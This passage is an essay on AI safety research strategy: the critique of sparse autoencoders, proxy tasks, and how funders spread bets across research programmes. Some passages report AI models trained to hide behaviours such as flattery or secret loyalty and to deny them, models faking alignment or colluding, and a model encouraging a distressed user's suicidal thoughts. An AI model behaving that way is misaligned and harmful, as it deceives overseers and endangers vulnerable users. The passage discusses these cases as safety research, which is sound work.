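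The tool did help in another way, by showing that only the harmless training examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well just by looking for question marks. The team removed such differences, which presumably helped the linear probe as well. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could also spot flaws in datasets. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote that paper, so it was not fully independent of the DeepMind work. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how the researchers on that paper, who wanted sparse autoencoders to win, repeatedly misread results as promising until they looked hard for a strong method to compare against.

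Smith and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability, and paused fundamental research on them. The team still recommends them for finding things nobody thought to look for. While using them to study why models give made-up answers, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, whom the team supervised, stumbled on directions that were active only for people or things the model could recall facts about. Changing those directions made the model give made-up answers about unfamiliar names, or respond that it didn't know familiar ones.

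The harmful-prompt result is less decisive than it looks, because Smith and colleagues later said they were no longer sure whether even an ideal sparse autoencoder should beat a linear probe at this task. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case a tool that finds concepts correctly would still do worse than a probe. They gave more weight to the overall pattern, because other groups had reported similar failures when trying to remove knowledge from models or steer them. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods.

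The team now thinks its old measure misled it, and that it would have learnt faster by using proxy tasks from the start. That seems right, but it's a weak argument against curiosity-driven research. The researchers spent months improving a clear measure, which is closer to directed research than to following a question wherever it leads. The problem was that nobody had connected that measure to anything people wanted.

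### What researchers have found since

Work in 2026 has given more reason to doubt reconstruction scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data built from 3,200 known features to check whether sparse autoencoders found them. In the more realistic of its two set-ups, four leading types of sparse autoencoder all scored about 71% on reconstruction, but three of them found only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth found 43%.

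They also trained sparse autoencoders on real language models while holding some components at or close to random values. If the standard tests measure whether an autoencoder has learnt something meaningful, these partly random versions should do much worse than ordinary ones. They scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of making precise edits to a model's knowledge.

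Some of those standard tests are tasks, so replacing a reconstruction score with a task isn't enough on its own. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six measures from the most widely used set. Two could give a sparse autoencoder lower scores the longer it trained, and Chanin advises against using them at all. Most of the others were too noisy to distinguish similar designs. On several measures, repeating the training with different random starting points changed which design scored best, so a researcher who ran the comparison once would have picked a winner largely by luck.

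The DeepMind team still hoped that sparse autoencoders would be good for discovery, but results so far are mixed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it. They gave an AI investigator various tools and counted how often it identified the behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58% with the best tool, which used a second AI to write many openings for the target model to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. This was a discovery task, so the result should worry people who defend them as discovery tools. However, the investigator was a fairly small model that saw the autoencoder's output on just 50 general prompts, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that such agents often fail to use good evidence,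 so a skilled person might have done better.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and concludes that people disagree about sparse autoencoders partly because they use them for different purposes. Researchers may want to recover a model's true features, describe features in words, explain how the model computes its answer, or perform a practical task, and success at one doesn't imply success at another. How useful the tool seems also depends heavily on the strength of the method it is compared with. These findings fit the DeepMind team's experience, but they also mean that failure on a proxy task is evidence against the tool only for similar purposes.

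### An exploratory project that passed

The team's best example of its rules for exploration is a project by Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, whom it also supervised. They wanted to know what a model learns when developers train it to reason at length before answering. Reasoning models met the first rule because they were new and important, and the standard tools often failed on them.

Venhoff and Arcuschin began with text written by a reasoning model and measured, word by word, how far that model's predictions differed from those of the base model, the version before reasoning training. The two mostly agreed. The big differences came at the start of certain sentences, especially ones beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. When the researchers supplied the "Wait" and let the base model continue, it was decent at backtracking too. This suggested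 that the base model could already backtrack but didn't start doing so at the right points.

They came up with a test only after that. They built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. A steering vector then pushed the base model to backtrack. If the hypothesis was right, the hybrid should recover much of the reasoning model's advantage, and in the first version it did.

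Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues later extended the test to nine pairs of models and to habits of reasoning other than backtracking, in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). They found the habits with a very small sparse autoencoder, which supports using the tool for discovery. They then measured how far the hybrid closed the gap in maths scores between the base model and the reasoning model. For example, a hybrid that got 70% of the problems right would close three-quarters of the gap between a base model at 40% and a reasoning model at 80%.

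The answer depended on how the reasoning model was trained. For models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, the hybrid closed about 76% of the gap on average while steering only 5–12% of the words. For models trained to imitate another model's written reasoning, it closed about 11%. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation gives it new ones. The original insight therefore held for reinforcement learning but was largely false for imitation, which the researchers could not have known without the test.

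### Lindsey's team and the Assistant persona

Lindsey works differently, as the DeepMind team itself notes. His group takes an interesting question or behaviour and tries things until it understands what is going on. He finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not much help along the way, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. The DeepMind team uses the work on Sonnet 4.5 to illustrate proxy tasks, but even that work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use.

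The Assistant persona project began with the question "What is the Assistant?" A small team led by Christina Lu spent a month or two trying things without a crisp goal. This work led to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), in which three language models played 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive, and answered the same 240 questions in each. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity for each role, then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, characters such as ghosts and bards were at one end and consultants and reviewers were at the other. Each model's ordinary Assistant character was almost at the consultants' end.

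That gave the team something to test. Models drifted away from the Assistant end during long conversations, especially with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature, and sometimes behaved harmfully. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, a model encouraged suicidal thoughts. When Lu and colleagues kept the models' activity along this direction within its normal range, the models gave fewer harmful or bizarre responses and lost none of their abilities. The DeepMind team accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if its members had tried to think of proxy tasks from the start.

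The DeepMind team gives two reasons why Lindsey's group can relax the rules. The group is often among the first to look inside a new frontier model and can see private training data, so it still has plenty to discover by chance. It also has great research taste, a sense of which leads are worth following. The DeepMind team expects neither reason to apply to many of its readers.

Privileged access can't explain the persona result, though. Anyone can download the three models in *The Assistant Axis*, so an outside group with enough computing power could have done the same experiments. That leaves taste, which is hard to check in advance because the best evidence of it is past success. It is also unclear whether the project could have continued under the DeepMind rules, which allow two weeks and one extension of similar length, or about a month in total. The DeepMind team says elsewhere that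 researchers can treat the limit as a check-in and carry on if they see signs of progress, but that makes the rule much softer, and the decision then depends largely on who judges the signs.

### Whether tests crowd out understanding

Critics of this approach worry that projects will continue or end based on their scores, whether or not the work taught anyone how models think. The DeepMind team agrees that proxies are dangerous. A lie detector that only notices when a model writes "I should lie now" could do very well on a test and miss any serious deception. The team tells researchers to keep looking for ways that work could do well on the proxy without advancing the North Star, and to change the proxy when they find one.

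The team's main answer is that researchers can test their understanding with a proxy task. In one example, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Researchers can also test their understanding by making a prediction and checking it. If a single direction inside a model controls whether it refuses requests, then removing that direction should stop it refusing. Projects of this kind don't have to beat a simpler method, which the team requires mainly when researchers propose a new technique.

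This answers much of the criticism, since it would admit work such as the prediction about very long lists from Gao's sparse circuits. But tests of understanding can be flawed too. The team notes that some people found the hidden goal through what amounted to a clever search of the training documents, a few of which were obviously suspicious. It wants an explanation to matter for safety as well as pass a test, and thinks ambitious reverse-engineering should be judged by what it achieves on tasks. Gao's measures, which assess how completely researchers understand a circuit, would not satisfy the team.

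The approach helps least with problems that have no good test yet. For example, future models might reason in lists of numbers instead of words, and detecting deception in them could be extremely important, but the team usually prefers to wait until such models exist before working on the problem. A commenter proposed an exception for researchers who can explain why a proxy task is hard to find and why the work is still worth doing. The reply was that this seemed reasonable but was a high bar. Most work on agent foundations would have to meet that bar.

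### Is there too much curiosity-driven work?

People like Ngo argue that basic science has heavier tails, meaning that a few projects produce far more than all the rest, and that a two-week limit would cut those projects off. The team thinks this might be true. Its members disagree about how much weight to give the argument, but they agree that some part of the field should do undirected work.

The team's argument concerns what an additional researcher should work on. Many researchers find curiosity-driven science the most appealing kind of work, so the team expects them to do more of it than its value justifies, and would like the typical interpretability researcher to become more pragmatic. Nanda had made a similar argument about the whole field in July 2025, when he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that mechanistic interpretability was probably oversubscribed compared with other safety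 work, because it is an attractive puzzle and has better teaching materials. The field had grown from a handful of researchers to a few hundred in about five years.

This growth shows that the subject is popular, but not that too many people are following their curiosity. A headcount by topic doesn't distinguish someone who studies sparse autoencoders out of curiosity from someone who studies them to raise a score. The team itself found it "pretty hard to tell" whether ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded.

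The concession about heavy tails also makes the claim harder to support. Suppose one curiosity-driven project in 200 produces 1,000 units of value and the others produce nothing, while every pragmatic project produces three. The curiosity-driven projects are the better bet, because they average five units each. But someone who has watched 50 of them has a 78% chance of having seen only failures, which would probably lead them to conclude that the field does too much of this work. These numbers are invented, and the true ones could just as easily favour pragmatism, but a few years of disappointing experience can't establish which kind of project is worth more on average.

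Ngo and Braun, by contrast, have the impression that too few safety researchers take on ambitious questions. Both sides could be right, because they are describing different groups. The DeepMind team is talking mainly about interpretability, which attracts people who like puzzles, while Ngo is talking about all of AI safety, including tests of dangerous abilities, forecasting and policy. Nanda himself told Wiblin that he was concerned by how few people seemed excited about trying to actually solve alignment. If both sides are right, the field could gain from interpretability researchers testing their ideas sooner and from people elsewhere in AI safety taking up more open questions.

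## The case for spreading money over different bets

Ngo and the DeepMind team disagree about what the next researcher should work on. A third position is that the field doesn't need a single answer. If researchers work from different assumptions, some will probably be right, and a funder can do well without knowing in advance which.

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017) that teams should start from different assumptions, so that at least some of the assumptions would be right. Safety researchers want to protect people from future systems whose design and objectives nobody knows yet, so she expected some of their work to turn out useless.

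Krakovna first asked how closely future AI will resemble current systems. Researchers who expect a close resemblance have good reason to test current systems, while others have more reason to work from first principles or ask which other designs would be safe. She thought safety researchers in industry tended to assume more similarity than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did. Groups also differed on whether to specify a goal directly or have the system learn it from people, and on whether a general AI would be one unified agent or many separately trained parts that could check each other.

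Krakovna then looked for reasonable assumptions that few people were exploring, such as the one about separate parts. For the same reason, she defended the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose research was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was using. On this view, the value of a project depends partly on what everyone else is doing. She also liked the idea of funders screening proposals for quality and then holding a lottery among those that passed.

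One example on her list was a system that learnt to do a backflip from people's feedback, and developers now use the same basic method to train chatbots. But she didn't mention language models, which most safety researchers now study. She warned readers to look out for "unknown unknowns", but a funder can only spread money over possibilities that somebody has thought of. This is a reason to fund some blue-skies research, since people who choose their own questions may think of the missing assumptions.

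### Hits-based giving

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave a different reason to accept failures. In an essay on what it called hits-based giving, it said it would fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail, as long as the expected value was high enough. Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. By this measure, a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths equals one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of preventing none.

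The essay's main evidence came from the history of philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on farming in poor countries that led to the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. One success of that size could make up for many failures.

Open Philanthropy concluded that some sensible rules work badly for this kind of giving. Funders who insist on strong evidence will mostly support ideas that others have already explored. If many people have to agree on a grant, they will probably choose something defensible rather than extraordinary. Open Philanthropy recommended leaving decisions to a few people who know the subject deeply, and giving strong leaders money with few conditions.

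The funder's current policy is more cautious. In *Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving expects many grants to do about as well as predicted, with a few successes providing a disproportionate share of the benefit. It suspects that its estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which it sees as a practical reason to prefer safer options. It also won't fund a project unless it is sure what success would look like. A funder can therefore accept large risks and still reject blue-skies research. Lu's team, for example, could hardly have described success when it had only the question "What is the Assistant?"

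Hits-based giving doesn't necessarily produce a varied portfolio either. A funder who only wants the highest total expected value could pay for ten versions of one idea, because the projects' expected values add up even if they would all fail for the same reason. Having few decision-makers makes this more likely, because their grants will share their blind spots. The 2016 essay accepted some risk of an intellectual bubble in order to find unusual ideas. In AI safety this risk affects the whole field, because Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor.

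### Why it matters whether bets fail together

Suppose a funder supports ten research programmes, each with a 10% chance of success. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%.

Now suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, for example that future systems will work much like today's, and that this assumption has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each programme has a 20% chance of success, independently of the others. If it is false, they all fail. Each programme still has a 10% chance overall, and the expected number of successes is still one. But the chance of at least one success is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 45%. All the successes occur when the assumption is true, and the funder will then often get two or more.

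This is only a problem if a second success is worth less than the first. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), the philosopher Michael Strevens gives the example of two cures for the same disease, which may do less good together than the sum of what each would do alone because they help some of the same patients. Alignment is probably similar, since the first method that reliably works on very capable systems would be worth much more than the second.

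The funder might therefore prefer a less promising programme if it fails for different reasons. An eleventh programme that relies on the shared assumption and has the same 10% chance of success as the others raises the chance that at least one programme succeeds by about 1.1 percentage points. An independent programme with a 2% chance of success raises it by about the same amount.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this reasoning to alignment methods that developers might use together as layers of protection. If each of ten layers fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the layers always fail together, all ten fail 10% of the time, as often as a single layer would.

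Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that could make them fail. Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into current training: learning from human feedback, learning from another AI's feedback, and training a strong model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor. They share almost all their weaknesses. For example, all three could fail if models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. Debate between two AI systems in front of a human judge has a different set of weaknesses, as does changing a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a method whose failures are less correlated with those of other methods, even if it fails more often.

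Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it isn't always consistent. For example, they write that one method, iterated amplification, may be prone to deception and to collusion between AI systems, but they mark it as safe from both in their table. They also found that the methods least like current practice tend to require the largest sacrifices. One of these is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. They think it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, giving companies a strong incentive not to use it. A funder who chooses bets only for their variety may end up with a method that works but nobody adopts.

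OpenAI made a similar argument in 2026 to explain its grant for independent research. It puts much of its own alignment effort into methods meant to keep pace with more capable models, and these methods often require frontier models and a lot of computing power. But it also thinks progress towards AGI may depend on breakthroughs that change the alignment problem. If today's main methods then fail to scale, it expects "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" from outside the labs to be especially important.

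This is a significant concession from a company that relies on those methods. It is also convenient, because OpenAI can carry on with its own plans while other people prepare for those plans to fail. Funding outside research also doesn't guarantee that the bets are independent. The Alignment Project, which the grant supports, covers subjects from cryptography to cognitive science, but a cryptographer and a cognitive scientist could both be assuming that labs will have years to adopt their ideas, and both projects will fail if that assumption is wrong.

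### How to divide researchers between two methods

Each programme's chance of success, treated as fixed so far, also depends on how many people work on it. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build toy models. Everyone agrees that the photographs give each chemist a better chance, so everyone uses them. In Kitcher's story, only the toy models could have worked, so the chemists still haven't found the structure.

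Suppose ten researchers can choose between two methods that succeed or fail independently. With n researchers, method A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.7ⁿ) and method B with probability 0.3(1 − 0.7ⁿ). A's chance of success can't exceed 60% and B's can't exceed 30%, however many people join. Each new researcher closes 30% of the remaining gap to their method's limit, so the first few make the most difference.

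| Researchers on A and B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 58.3% | 0% | 58.3% |
| 9 and 1 | 57.6% | 9.0% | 61.4% |
| 8 and 2 | 56.5% | 15.3% | 63.2% |
| 7 and 3 | 55.1% | 19.7% | 63.9% |
| 6 and 4 | 52.9% | 22.8% | 63.7% |
| 5 and 5 | 49.9% | 25.0% | 62.4% |

The best split is seven and three, even though everyone knows A is the better method. Kitcher's own algebra is simpler because he assumes the two methods can't both succeed, so their chances add. The best split is then six and four, with a 76% chance of success.

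Individual researchers have little reason to choose this split. If nine people are using A, the tenth can join a method with a 58% chance of success or work alone on B, which has a 9% chance. Someone who just wants to be on the successful method will join A, even though that adds less than one percentage point to the group's chance of success and working on B would add almost four.

Kitcher shows that less noble motives can help divide researchers between methods. Suppose the researchers want a prize, and everyone using a successful method has an equal chance of winning it. When all ten use A, each has a 5.8% chance of the prize, so someone will switch to B for a 9% chance. A second person will follow, because two people on B would each have about a 7.7% chance, compared with 6.4% for staying on A. A third would have only a 6.6% chance on B, compared with 7.1% on A, so the group settles at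 eight on A and two on B. The group's chance of success is then about 63%, almost as high as with the best split.

Kitcher also gives historical examples. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical arguments seemed to show that continents couldn't move, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift, which turned out to be right. Joseph Priestley kept defending the phlogiston theory of burning after almost all other chemists had given it up, but he was wrong. Kitcher thinks it was good for science that both persisted. Because he includes a failure, his argument depends less on choosing successful examples than the stories about Newton and Darwin do.

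Kitcher asks what a "philosopher-monarch" with complete control over scientists would do. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving is fairly close to that position. It could fund a seven-and-three split directly, without relying on prizes, but it would have to guess the two formulas.

### What later models change

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Strevens used a similar argument to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. This rule makes a crowded project less attractive, because each person on it is less likely to be first. His later paper on herding examines how the rule can fail, leaving far too many people on one programme. If Nanda is right that too many people work on mechanistic interpretability, this may have happened in AI safety.

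Kitcher also assumed that everyone can tell at once whether an answer is correct. This assumption fits alignment poorly, because a method may look successful on today's models and fail on later ones. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that rewarding only the first discovery discourages scientists from repeating each other's work, and that Kitcher and Strevens rely on strong assumptions about how well findings hold up. Drori's experiments on sparse circuits, for example, revealed problems that the original tests had missed. A portfolio therefore needs people who check results as well as people who pursue new ideas.

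These models also assume that each scientist knows what all the others are doing. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes simulations by Kevin Zollman that drop this assumption. Groups of ten simulated scientists tried to work out which of two hypotheses was true, using noisy experiments of their own and of the colleagues they were connected to. Groups in a ring, where each scientist heard from only two others, reached the truth more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone. With more communication, a few misleading early results could convince the whole group. But when the fully connected groups did reach the truth, they were about five times faster. AI safety is a small field in which many researchers read the same forums, so it may be closer to the fully connected groups.

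A third kind of model treats research as exploration. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon placed simulated scientists on a map where each point was a way of studying a topic and its height showed how much that approach could reveal. "Followers" moved towards good approaches that others had already tried, and "mavericks" avoided them. Four hundred mavericks explored 90% of the valuable approaches, while four hundred followers found only 17%, even with more time. Adding a few mavericks to a group of followers also made the group explore much more.

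Much of this apparently strong support for paying people to be different came from programming errors. In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) found mistakes in the code for two of the three strategies. One was the control strategy, in which scientists ignored each other and climbed whenever they found higher ground. After they corrected it, 100 scientists using this strategy explored 67% of the valuable approaches in 200 steps, compared with 37% for 100 mavericks.

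Alexander and colleagues accept that diversity can help, but argue that its benefits depend on the shape of the map, which real scientists can't see. On more rugged maps, where the value of one choice depends on many others, copying other people's successes often made no difference. *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* (Thoma 2014) is more favourable to diversity. Its model has "explorers", who try new approaches, and "extractors", who develop promising ones. An early draft by Thoma reports that dividing the work helped in every case except when scientists could only move to approaches very close to their current one. Weisberg and Muldoon studied only that kind of movement.

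A funder therefore can't use the simulations to decide how many mavericks to support. Kitcher's simpler result is more secure because it doesn't depend on a map. When each extra researcher adds less to the leading method than the one before, and a second method might work where the first fails, moving someone to the second can help even if it is much worse. In the numerical example, moving one researcher to B would still help slightly if B's ceiling were 6% instead of 30%.

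### Weak projects and small grants

A portfolio can become an excuse for funding weak work, because almost any project differs from the others and its supporters can claim that it covers a neglected assumption. Krakovna partly addresses this by asking for reasonable assumptions and a quality screen, though a screen may also remove the strangest ideas.

By the earlier arithmetic, adding an independent programme with a 2% chance of success to the ten correlated ones is as useful as adding another correlated programme with a 10% chance. If the independent programme's chance is 0.02%, it is only a hundredth as useful. Being different makes a project's chance of success more valuable, not larger, so applicants should still have to explain how their idea could work. Even so, nobody can reliably tell a 2% idea from a 0.02% one. A funder can reasonably count difference in a project's favour, but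 shouldn't award a grant on that basis alone.

Spreading money also means smaller grants, and some projects achieve nothing below a certain size. Suppose method B in the example has no chance of success with fewer than four researchers, and a 25% chance with four or more. The split of seven and three now has a 55% chance of success, compared with 58% for putting everyone on A, because the three people moved to B achieve nothing there. A split of six and four gives about 65%.

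In this case a prize doesn't help, because nobody gains by being the first to leave A. Kitcher's solution is to have laboratory directors who can move several people at once. A funder can do the equivalent by making fewer grants, each large enough to give its idea a fair test. Coefficient Giving sometimes offers grantees more than they asked for, and makes grants lasting several years so that organisations can hire with confidence. A funder with little money may have to choose between two proper attempts and ten that are all too small. If it can't afford even two, several funders have to share the portfolio, and each would need to know what the others are supporting.

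### Returns that nobody can estimate

Hits-based giving depends on rare successes being large enough to make up for the failures, and it is hard to check whether they are. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a post on an effective altruism forum, proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 to anyone who would do it.

Coefficient Giving has since published examples of both. One hit is its support, from 2017, for David Baker's work on designing proteins with machine learning, which helped him win a Nobel Prize in 2024. One disappointment is research on altering mosquitoes to fight malaria, which has advanced the science but not yet saved lives. These examples show that large successes happen, but not how often, because the funder chose which grants to describe. None of its three main successes is in AI safety, where it may take many years to learn whether a grant prevented a disaster.

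Coefficient Giving's staff also forecast how likely their grants are to succeed and later check those forecasts against the results. These checks can show whether grants rated at 20% succeed about 20% of the time, but they are much less informative about a one-in-a-thousand chance of an enormous success.

An advantage of spreading money over different assumptions is that a funder can check for variety without knowing how valuable the best outcome would be. For example, it can see that eight of ten grantees expect future AI to resemble current language models. It still has to decide how much to spend on each assumption, and the models can't be used to decide this without probabilities. But judging whether two projects would fail for the same reason is often easier than judging how much good either would do, and researchers who disagree about a project's value can often agree about what it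 assumes.

### Bets that can do harm

A bet can also do harm, which the argument so far has ignored. Shah guessed that almost any part of AI safety had at least a 10% chance of making things worse. If a funder supports ten independent directions with a 10% chance of harm each, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them does harm. This is the same calculation that made ten independent bets look attractive, so spreading money raises both the chance that something succeeds and the chance that something goes wrong.

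One research project's success may not make up for the damage it does to another. Suppose one team's study of how networks learn helps companies build much more capable models, while another team is working on a theory of alignment that needs ten more years. The first team's work may leave the second with only five years. Each grant could have looked good to the funder on its own, but the first made the second less valuable.

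Coefficient Giving considers the worst plausible outcome of each grant and looks for projects where that outcome is acceptable. This is sensible for foreseeable dangers, such as publishing a method that would directly improve AI capabilities. It works less well for blue-skies research, where both good and bad results are hard to foresee. A funder can still ask how a project's success would affect the rest of its portfolio if everyone, including the companies training the largest models, could use the result.

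## Whether useful results can be foreseen

Ngo believes that the most important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to foresee. Funders who ask for a theory of change, or for an early test, assume that people can foresee at least some results. American officials and scientists had a similar disagreement in the 1960s, and several groups tried to settle it by counting. They traced successful technologies back to the research behind them.

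### Tracing weapons back to research

The first of these studies was *Project Hindsight* (1969), done for the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering. Teams of specialists studied 20 weapons and other military systems, including the Polaris missile, a torpedo and a transport aircraft. They compared each system with the older one it had replaced, picked out the new science and technology, and traced each item back to "events", in which someone had a new idea and first tested it. Each team had about three months per system, and together they documented 710 events.

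Most of the people behind these events had a military problem to solve. About 61% of the events came from work to meet a requirement of a specific system. According to figures the project's leaders published in 1967, 91% of the events were technological and 9% were scientific. Only two events, or 0.3%, came from undirected research, which is done to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem.

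Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed the project, warned readers not to conclude that undirected research was useless. His teams had looked at work from roughly 1946 to 1963, and some undirected research took 20 years or more to reach a weapon, compared with about nine years for basic research on an assigned problem. Comparing a weapon with an older system also excluded any science that both used. Engineers relied constantly on Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, but they had learnt them as students. Because every event counted once, the transistor had no more weight than a minor refinement.

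The project also found that people had poor foresight even in directed work. Developers of the Bullpup missile, the C-141 aircraft and the Lance missile were wrongly assured before they began that the necessary science and technology already existed. About 41% of the Lance events happened after development had started. In at least four other cases, researchers whose colleagues doubted their approach had to leave and find funding elsewhere, and their ideas later became the dominant technology. Isenson thought that reasonable cost-effectiveness rules would probably have stopped this work.

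### The reply from basic science

The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The study covers five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (used in early computer memories) and matrix isolation (a way of trapping unstable molecules for study). The researchers traced the key events behind them, going back as far as the 1850s. Their history of ferrites starts with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends with computers in the early 1950s. They classed about 70% of the events as research with no mission, about 20% as mission-oriented research and the rest as development.

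Comroe, the physiologist who wrote about the blue sky, studied heart and lung medicine with the anaesthetist Robert Dripps. According to *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003), the two worried that politicians would apply the lessons of weapons research to medicine. President Johnson had already said in 1966 that it was time "to zero in on the targets".

Comroe and Dripps asked 40 physicians to list the most important advances in their field, then had another 40 to 50 specialists vote on them. The top ten included open-heart surgery, drugs for high blood pressure and intensive care units. With the help of 144 consultants, Comroe and Dripps identified 137 bodies of knowledge that had to exist before these advances could be made. For open-heart surgery, these included blood typing, anaesthesia and ways of preventing clots. They examined about 4,000 articles and chose 529 as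 "key".

Comroe and Dripps reported in 1976 that 41% of the key articles had no clinical aim at the time and that 62% described basic research. Both figures are lower than the 70% in Linden's retelling. The two figures differ because Comroe and Dripps used an unusual definition, counting research as basic if it tried to explain the mechanism behind an effect, even if the researchers were thinking about a disease. At least a fifth of the key articles were therefore both basic and clinically oriented, which makes them more like Pasteur's work than like research driven by curiosity alone.

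### An attempt to repeat the study

Grant and colleagues tried to repeat this work for the intensive care of newborn babies. They surveyed 1,758 health professionals, and 45% replied. The top three advances were mechanical ventilation, replacement surfactant (a substance that stops a premature baby's lungs from collapsing) and steroids given to the mother before birth.

Grant and colleagues could not then find a consistent way to decide which knowledge had been essential. For example, doctors had known about the steroids for years but used them widely only after statisticians combined the results of earlier trials. That made the statistical method essential too, and by that standard almost any science might be. Grant's team also could not find a rule for choosing key papers that another team could apply and get the same list. Comroe and Dripps had the same difficulty. When they asked outside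 reviewers to choose key articles for 42 of their topics, the reviewers picked an average of 8.4 per topic, compared with 6.7 for Comroe and Dripps.

Grant and colleagues switched to a mechanical method. They collected papers about each of five advances from 1995–99, took the 5% of earlier papers that these cited most, and repeated the step until they had four generations of papers. Only 2–21% of the papers were basic research, depending on the advance. They concluded that the original study was neither repeatable nor reliable, but admitted that their own also had serious weaknesses. They classed papers by the journal that published them, and an expert who checked 280 papers on steroids found 56 irrelevant.

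### How the time window shaped the answers

| Study | How far back it looked | Share of basic or undirected research |
|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | About 20 years | 0.3% |
| TRACES | Up to about a century | About 70% |
| Comroe and Dripps | No fixed limit | 62% |
| Grant and colleagues | Typically 13–21 years from oldest to newest generation | 2–21% |

The studies found mostly basic research when they looked back a long way, and little of it when they did not. Grant and colleagues used a short window unintentionally, because their four generations of papers spanned only about 17 years for most of the advances.

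In the TRACES figures, 70% of the research with no mission had already happened by 20 years before an innovation, compared with only 38% of the mission-oriented research. Out of every 100 events, someone who looked at just the last 20 years would see 21 with no mission, about 12 mission-oriented ones and perhaps all 10 development events. Research with no mission would make up about half of the events they saw, compared with 70% of all events.

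The time window therefore explains only part of the disagreement with Project Hindsight. Fewer of the Hindsight events dated from the start of its period, so a slightly longer window might not have added much. The choice of technologies probably mattered too, because Hindsight's teams mostly studied improvements to existing kinds of weapon, while the TRACES researchers chose new inventions. Each sponsor also had something to gain from its study's findings. The Defense Department's study found that the department had paid for most of the research its weapons used, and the National Science Foundation's study found that innovation depended on the kind of research the foundation funded.

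In 1969 Graham Liggins was studying what makes sheep go into labour. He gave the animals steroids and noticed that lambs born far too early had well-aerated lungs, while many untreated lambs died of breathing problems. Grant and colleagues, who recount this history, think that nobody could have predicted the eventual benefit when the study was done. But once Liggins had seen the lambs, the possible use was plain, and he published a trial in women in 1972. Widespread use took more than twenty years longer, even though people could already foresee the treatment's use.

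### Why successes alone cannot give a success rate

Comroe and Dripps estimated what share of useful papers were basic. A funder needs to know what share of basic papers become useful. To compare basic research with other research, the funder would need this formula:

success rate of basic research ÷ success rate of other research = (B ÷ (1 − B)) × ((1 − A) ÷ A)

Here B is the basic share of the successes and A is the basic share of all research, including the failures. Comroe and Dripps put B at 62%, which makes the first part about 1.6. Basic research was therefore 1.6 times as likely as other research to succeed if half of all research was basic, but 0.4 times as likely if 80% was. None of the studies measured A, so even a perfect tracing of the successes couldn't show whether basic research was more or less likely to succeed.

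The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged that its teams had not studied failures, and reasonably explained that failure is hard to define. The Navaho missile, for example, never entered service but provided a lot of technology for other projects.

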